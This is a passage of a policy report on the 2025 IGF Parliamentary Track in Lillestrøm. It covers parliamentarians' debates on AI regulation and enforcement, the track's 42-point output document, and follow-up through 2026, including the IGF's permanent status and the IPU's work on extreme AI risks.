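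Meredith Veit, who researches technology and human rights at the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, said some governments warned against "clipping the wings" of AI while ignoring extensive evidence of harm that was already happening. She asked the panel how to resist this and keep the EU Act and its enforcement strong.

Her worry was topical because the US Congress was then considering a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The bill might have blocked rules such as California's on watermarking. The Senate removed the provision about a week after the session.

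Voss told her that he wanted to keep the Act strong, but that Europe also had to support the industry because AI was creating a great deal of wealth and Europe was behind two other regions. The EU later made the same compromise when it kept the high-risk duties but delayed them. For Veit, the obvious drawback of the delay is that someone treated unfairly by a hiring system in 2026 cannot rely on duties that start at the end of 2027, though older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

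Veit gave no examples, but Saber had already given some. Besides the girl in the village, Saber mentioned the flood of unverifiable videos during the war in Iran a few days earlier, and reports that military use of AI had increased civilian deaths in the region. The EU Act would not help with military use, because it does not apply to military systems.

### Who would enforce the law?

Hossam Elgamal, an African business representative, asked who would implement AI regulation. Most countries have a telecoms regulator, but he thought these bodies could no longer cope with regulating digital society, let alone AI. Many countries in the global South also had no policy on exchanging data, which he considered a necessary first step. Because AI is global, he said, separate national laws would be hard to enforce across borders, a problem countries had already faced in cybersecurity. The captions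 garble Elgamal's name, which is given here as it appears in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments* (2025).

Saber's answer was the Egyptian council, though she stressed that the right body depends on each country's institutions. In January 2026 Egypt's Cabinet renamed the council and added quantum computing and other emerging technologies to the council's remit, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. This gave the council more subjects to deal with, but not clearly the power over ministries that Saber wanted. The communications minister chairs it, according to Middle East AI News, and may find it awkward to discipline other ministers.

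Voss admitted that the EU might lack capacity too. It was building up a central AI Office and writing guidelines, but somebody still has to make decisions that hold up in court. Member states were not ready either. Finland's government did not propose a supervisory authority and a board to impose fines until May 2025. That October, Germany's Federal Council, which represents the country's states, asked for unified supervision in Germany and, in the long term, a joint European authority. This would help achieve the single interpretation Voss wanted. Nobody really answered Elgamal's wider question about enforcement across borders.

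### Homegrown or borrowed law

Waiting for bigger countries, as Goñi proposed, can mean ending up with their rules. A Kenyan parliamentarian had raised this problem two days earlier, in the track's first session on disinformation. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, he recalled that the rest of the world had been expected to follow American and European models of data protection. He added that AI systems depended on dominant languages, which put African countries at a further disadvantage. He asked whether they should adapt old laws or write new ones themselves, and whether he could say "Kenya first" or should see what others were doing and "copy/paste that".

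Abdelouahab Yagoubi of Algeria recommended that African countries cooperate on a framework and follow developments elsewhere. He mentioned an Algerian proposal and called Saudi Arabia a good model. Camille Grenier of the Forum on Information and Democracy pointed to Brazil, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic. Grenier found the way Latin America makes laws more interesting than the content of those laws.

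These were not strong examples of homegrown law. Yagoubi said the Algerian proposal came after the EU's AI Act, and according to the IPU it had not yet reached parliament. The IPU's Saudi entry covers an ethics centre and recommendations, but no general AI law. Brazil's bill takes its risk-based approach from the EU, whose Act has also influenced legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye.

Borrowing from foreign laws helps a small parliament because companies already know the rules and lawmakers can learn from others' mistakes. Saber borrowed heavily but adapted her bill to Egypt, adding incentives for the sectors she thought the country needed most and giving its existing AI council more authority. But a country that copies the European law without having regulators like Europe's gets legal duties without enforcement, which was also Elgamal's problem.

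### More active parliaments, and who trains them

Parliaments have become more active on AI, or at least their work has become more visible. The IPU's tracker covered 37 countries in June 2025, 57 that December (IPU, 2025), and 68 on 25 May 2026, about a third of the world's countries. Part of the increase probably comes from better reporting, since the IPU was asking members in Lillestrøm about work it had missed, and some countries may have been active for years before they were listed.

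The threshold for inclusion on the list is also low. Burkina Faso is included because members questioned a minister about AI, and Singapore is included even though, according to the start of its entry, its parliament has had no comprehensive legislative discussion of AI. In its notice for a 2026 webinar on parliamentary oversight, the IPU acknowledged that most parliaments were still working out how to organise their work on AI.

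Many members also had a lot to learn. Voss sometimes felt that politicians were a bigger problem than the technology, and hoped that every parliament had at least one member who understood AI better than average. Saber took courses and interviewed people before drafting her bill. Yasmin Al Douri, co-founder of the youth organisation Responsible Technology Hub, thought lawmakers also misjudged the people they wanted to protect. After Voss said that young people find it hard to tell what is real online, Al Douri replied that they were better at spotting deepfakes than their elders.

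That morning, Google and the IPU had offered legislators and officials two hours of training, "Foundations of AI & Cloud Policy", with support from the IGF secretariat. Google has technical expertise that few parliaments can afford, but it also sells the cloud services and AI systems that these laws would regulate, so it has an interest in what legislators come to see as sensible policy. The IPU's involvement may have provided some balance, but the programme does not list the trainers or show who chose the material.

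## What does the output document ask for, and what came of it?

The output document is a four-page declaration dated 24 June 2025. In it, the parliamentarians on the track call for 42 steps by parliaments, platforms and international bodies. Most of the steps are general, none is binding, and only one has a date. By December 2026 some of the steps had been taken, but mostly through work that the organisers had begun earlier.

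### How the organisers wrote it

Andy Richardson of the IPU and Celine Bal of the IGF secretariat wrote the draft with help from others, using points they had heard members make. They circulated it on the morning of 24 June and received written comments by the closing session late that afternoon, according to the captions in IGF's *Closing remarks and key messages from the Parliamentary Track* (2025). Richardson reported broad agreement and proposed additions on the environmental impact of technology, the inclusion of groups such as people with disabilities, and the balance between security and free expression. Nobody objected to the additions.

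A delegate who had asked for the environmental passage explained that AI uses a great deal of energy and that the track had hardly discussed this. The delegate said the one exception was the previous evening "in the parliament", which must mean the visit to the Storting in Oslo. That visit may therefore have helped to get energy use into the text. According to the captions in IGF's *From dialogue to action* (2025), another guest, a former parliamentarian from Timor-Leste, said that the Norwegians had presented a more accountable kind of AI, and contrasted it with "black box" systems whose conclusions nobody can trace. In the Storting's talk on transparent AI, "transparent" therefore seems to have referred to how a system reaches its answers, though this is only one listener's impression.

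Some participants, whom Richardson did not name, had asked the organisers to delete references to the IGF, to international processes and to civil society. He said these requests did not match the majority view and that he would set them aside unless someone wanted to argue for them. Nobody did, and there was no vote.

An Algerian delegate then presented three reservations for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Mediterranean. The delegate was probably Abdelouahab Yagoubi, who had spoken for the assembly the day before. Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Closing Closing Remarks and Key Messages From the Parliamentary Track* (2025) gives the fuller version of the reservations. The assembly wanted respect for national sovereignty, so that each parliament could regulate platforms and content in its own way. It also wanted safeguards for basic freedoms, with clearer definitions of terms such as "harmful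 content", and more support for parliaments in the southern and eastern Mediterranean.

The final preamble says that parliaments regulate the digital space according to their "own legal, cultural and societal frameworks", which is almost the delegate's wording. The organisers probably added the line in response, though it may already have been in the draft. The final text also includes support for parliaments in the global South. It has no definitions, which is a weakness because a government can stretch an undefined term like "harmful content" to cover its critics.

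The document is written in the name of the parliamentarians, but they had less than a day to read it and only minutes to discuss it. The organisers also had an interest in the result, because some of its requests are for more work by the IGF and the IPU.

### The seven calls

The IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2025) groups its 42 requests under seven numbered calls. It addresses three of the calls and 23 of the requests to parliaments.

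Call 2, on false information and harmful content, asks parliaments to pass laws that counter online harms and respect human rights, to hold platforms accountable, to teach media literacy, and to support independent media. It does not ask them to punish people for spreading falsehoods, so the cautious side of the debate largely prevailed. Call 5 is broader and includes data protection, digital identity, young people's participation, the harassment of candidates, and training for members and their staff. Call 6 encourages parliaments to cooperate within their regions, share "good and bad practices" and develop harmonised legal frameworks. Harmonisation is hard to reconcile with the line on each parliament's own framework, and the document does not state which takes priority.

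Under call 4, platforms should enforce their own terms of use, moderate content in line with human rights, and give users the same protection "wherever they may be". Zafar Alizoda of Tajikistan had asked for almost exactly that at the round table. The call includes no measures for dealing with platforms that refuse, although parliaments could use the legal mandates suggested in call 2.

In call 3, the output document asks everyone who takes part in the IGF to help protect elections by sharing information about threats and strengthening research into threats in languages other than English. That would help fill the gap in counts such as the German Marshall Fund's.

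In call 7, the parliamentarians asked the IGF, the IPU, UN bodies and others to invest more in training, give parliaments access to technical experts, and report on progress. Call 1, for more international cooperation to keep the internet open, is not directed at anyone in particular.

### What it says about AI

The document mentions AI throughout, but none of its calls is specifically about AI. The preamble mentions the risks of "unregulated emerging technologies" such as AI, and lists deepfakes and algorithmic bias among the threats that countries should counter without harming free expression. It also welcomes the work parliaments have already started on AI.

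The practical requests are these:

- Parliaments should set standards for the accountability and transparency of platforms' algorithms.
- They should support initiatives on content provenance, such as watermarking.
- They should explore "agile and anticipatory" ways to govern new technologies, which means preparing for problems before they are widespread.
- They should promote energy-efficient infrastructure and keep AI development in line with climate commitments, including the Paris Agreement.
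- Platforms should build AI tools that find and counteract online harms.
- They should give researchers preferential access to "data and processes" from generative AI systems.

Parliaments should also contribute to two international AI meetings, the AI for Good Global Summit and the AI Impact Summit.

Of these requests, access for researchers demands the most from companies, because outsiders can check little about a commercial AI system without its maker's help. But it is unclear whether "processes" means training methods, safety tests or records of use. The request is also directed at "digital platforms", a term that may not cover every AI developer. Jennifer Chung, who moderated session 4, asked whether anybody from OpenAI was in the room and saw no hands raised.

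AI tools against online harm can also block legitimate content. A Lithuanian member told session 4 that YouTube kept blocking broadcasts by a parliamentary committee on suicide prevention because the committee's name contains the word "suicide". YouTube later restored them, while harmful videos stayed up. The member did not say whether software made those decisions, but crude automatic filters would make the same kind of mistake.

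The document does not specifically address the most capable AI models, or mention catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI. A speaker from the European Parliament had raised the most powerful models in session 4. The captions call him "Brandon", but his description of his role as the Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act fits Brando Benifei. He said the EU was finishing a code of practice, with help from experts outside Europe, for models that pose "systemic risks" because they are versatile and unpredictable. He admitted that public institutions struggled to check what such powerful companies did, and that they needed the companies' cooperation while trying to keep them from dictating the rules. The organisers had already circulated the draft when he spoke, and they did not add the subject.

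The output document sets no deadlines for parliaments or platforms. More surprisingly, it does not explicitly call for renewing the IGF's mandate, which was due to expire that year. The parliamentarians said they wanted to take part in the WSIS+20 review and asked for a firmer place for their track at future IGF events, a request that assumes the forum would continue. Some participants had wanted fewer references to the IGF, so a direct appeal for renewal might have been harder to agree on, but there is no record of anyone proposing one.

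### "More than talk"

At the closing session, several speakers doubted that the document would lead to anything. Anne McCormick of EY, an accounting and consulting firm, asked how to make it "more than talk" and suggested reviewing progress on every point after six months. Mahabd Al-Nasir, an Egyptian at his third IGF, wanted to see a table at the next meeting showing what had been achieved each year. In his view, participants went home with very good documents but never learned what parliaments or governments did with them.

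A Kenyan delegate, identified in the captions only by country, went further and called for work towards treaties or "universally binding conventions". The UN had already adopted a cybercrime convention in December 2024, and an Egyptian speaker in session 4 had asked why nobody was building on it. A general treaty on AI or platforms would be much harder to achieve, because participants in the room disagreed over national sovereignty.

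Other proposals were more modest. Amira Saber of Egypt had used an online collection of climate laws from around the world when drafting a climate bill, and she wanted the IPU and the IGF to build a similar "radar" for digital legislation. In session 4, a Nigerian senator who was about to lead work on his country's cybercrime law had asked for much the same thing, a portal where he could ask colleagues abroad for similar texts. The captions garble his name, but the offices he mentioned match those of Shuaib Afolabi Salisu in the IGF (2025) programme. He also wanted members of the US Congress to attend the next IGF and hear other countries' frustrations with American technology companies.

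Session 4 was an open discussion about cooperation between the yearly meetings, and many of its proposals concerned institutions. Rodrigo Goñi of Uruguay recommended parliamentary committees on the future, in which companies, academics and civil society would have a permanent place. Finland set up the first such committee in 1993, and Chile, Lithuania and the Philippines also have them, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. A representative of the African Union wanted parliamentarians to advise their countries' negotiators at the UN.

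Speakers also discussed whom to train. Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA, a digital policy organisation based in Uganda, pointed out that elections can remove newly trained members, so her organisation works with parliaments as institutions. UNESCO's representative similarly argued for training parliamentary staff, because they stay longer. EY's representative recommended independent checks on whether AI systems work as claimed. This is a sensible idea, though it would also bring business to auditors like EY.

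A Norwegian speaker, one of the few to report a measured result, said that a national group of police, banks and others working against digital fraud had blocked 61 million faked Norwegian phone numbers in six months. The group's task was much narrower than most of those in the output document, which probably made the result easier to measure.

Richardson answered the complaints at the end of the closing session. He said that action was a shared responsibility but that parliamentarians were central to it, because they can ask questions, hold hearings and advance the agenda in their own countries. He said the IPU would keep connecting them and tracking their work on AI. He did not take up the six-month review. He was right that neither the IPU nor the IGF can make a parliament act, but they could have published a yearly table without that power.

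### What happened to the requests

Four of the requests in calls 6 and 7 are specific enough to trace.

| Request | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Convey the track's outcomes to the world conference of parliamentary speakers in July 2025 | An IPU report from that summer has one sentence on the track and none of its recommendations |
| Publish regular progress reports on the IPU's 2024 AI resolution and its guidelines for AI in parliaments | The IPU continued its monthly list of parliamentary actions and passed a follow-up motion, but neither measures progress point by point |
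| Give the Parliamentary Track a firmer place at IGF events | The IGF continued regional meetings and planned a 2026 track |
| Take part in other international digital forums | Parliamentarians took part in UN digital meetings in Geneva in July 2025, and the IPU did so again in July 2026 |

The document gave a date for only one audience, the Sixth World Conference of Speakers of Parliament, a meeting of the heads of national parliaments. Participants in an Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) dialogue with the UN's telecommunications agency on 11 July 2025 learned that the conference would include a panel on parliaments' role in the digital future. The IPU's report on that subject, which may have been written for the panel, summarises the main demands of the previous year's document but says only that the Lillestrøm track "further advanced parliamentary engagement". The report's own recommendations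 build on the IPU's 2024 resolution. Someone may have presented the Lillestrøm document in person, but the report does not show it.

The 2024 resolution supports rules that leave room for innovation but include safeguards, along with parliamentary oversight and international cooperation, according to a concept note from the IPU (2025). The note was for a meeting in April 2025, so the IPU was already following up the resolution two months before the parliamentarians in Lillestrøm asked for progress reports.

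The IPU's committee on democracy and human rights returned to the resolution in April 2026. In *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee noted that more than 60 parliaments had taken significant action on AI. That count does not show whether they have done what the resolution calls for. The committee also asked members to train their staff and stay in contact with the IPU. It cited the resolution and a later declaration from Kuala Lumpur, but not the Lillestrøm document.

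The Parliamentary Track has continued to grow, as the document asked, but the growth began years earlier and might well have continued without it. The IGF held only a parliamentary round table in 2019 and 2020, introduced a longer programme in 2021, and later added regional meetings. In March 2026 it organised its fourth regional summit, in Montevideo with Uruguay's Chamber of Deputies (IGF, 2026). The West Africa Internet Governance Forum's *West Africa Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance 2026* (2026) announced a meeting of West African parliamentarians planned for May in Freetown. The secretariat also plans parliamentary sessions at the next annual IGF, which opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026.

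### A permanent forum

The biggest change for the track came in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly completed the WSIS+20 review and made the IGF a permanent UN forum. According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, the decision had broad support among member states. The Lillestrøm document did not call for the IGF's renewal, so there is little reason to credit it with this result.

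Governments disagreed more over whether the IGF should have a segment for governments. Supporters thought it would encourage governments to discuss digital policy with each other, and some saw it as a way to fulfil the Tunis Agenda's old promise of closer cooperation. Opponents feared that it would weaken the forum's multistakeholder character. The compromise calls for a "dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". CADE points out that the IGF already had separate tracks for groups such as parliamentarians. But governments have far more power than the other groups, so their own segment could have become the most important part of the forum.

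CADE's summary lists no provision on parliaments. The resolution could still help them indirectly, because it asks the IGF to report its outcomes to relevant UN bodies and calls on those bodies to take the outcomes into account. It also asks the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for the forum. Better funding would probably help the track, whose organisers depend on the secretariat.

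Concettina Cassa and Anriette Esterhuysen pointed out in CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF* in July 2026 that making the forum permanent does not ensure that anyone uses what it produces. They called for more timely outputs and stronger links to the places where policy is made.

### From Kuala Lumpur to extreme risks

The next large meeting of parliamentarians on AI took place in Kuala Lumpur from 28 to 30 November 2025. Richardson had already announced it at the Lillestrøm closing session, so it was not a result of the output document. The IPU organised it with Malaysia's parliament, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and the UN Development Programme, and about 200 members, staff and experts attended.

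Their declaration went further on AI than the Lillestrøm text. The parliamentarians called for global "redlines", or firm limits on the use of AI, according to *At joint IPU/CPA/UNDP Conference in Malaysia global legislators call for AI guardrails*, from the IPU's British group (BGIPU). They also warned that AI could displace workers on a massive scale, which the Lillestrøm text does not mention. Both texts cover false information, education and energy use. Several of the 13 Kuala Lumpur recommendations give parliaments more definite tasks, such as assessing their readiness for AI and reviewing existing privacy and cybersecurity laws, according to the IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025).

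Unlike the Lillestrøm programme, the Malaysian conference was entirely about AI, so the difference does not show that parliamentarians had changed their minds in five months. The conference's reading list, *AI policy resources*, includes the Lillestrøm document among many others.

At least one delegation, Kenya's, reported back to its Speaker in detail. The Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) describes the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than parliaments can legislate, and possible futures for parliaments up to 2040. In one, well-funded legislatures use advanced AI while poorer ones fall further behind. In another, technology companies fill the gap left by slow lawmakers. A report like this does not prove that the parliament acted, but it puts the subject before members who did not attend, as the critics in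 Lillestrøm had wanted.

In 2026 the IPU turned to the most serious dangers. Its web page on AI, IPU's *Artificial intelligence*, lists "potential extinction-level events" among the risks, and the organisation published an issue brief on what parliaments can do about extreme risks. It also organised a webinar on the subject, IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, with UN bodies, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and the IGF. The announcement names four areas of concern:

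- AI-enabled cyberattacks, including risks to the control of nuclear weapons
- help for non-experts in making biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

It refers to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched at the UN in September 2025 for a binding international agreement on what AI must never be built or used to do. The listed speakers included Benifei and Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives who had co-sponsored a bill on the oversight of advanced AI.

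Of the four dangers, only manipulation is a main theme of the Lillestrøm document. The document mentions cybersecurity as a general threat but doesn't mention AI-enabled attacks or the other two dangers.
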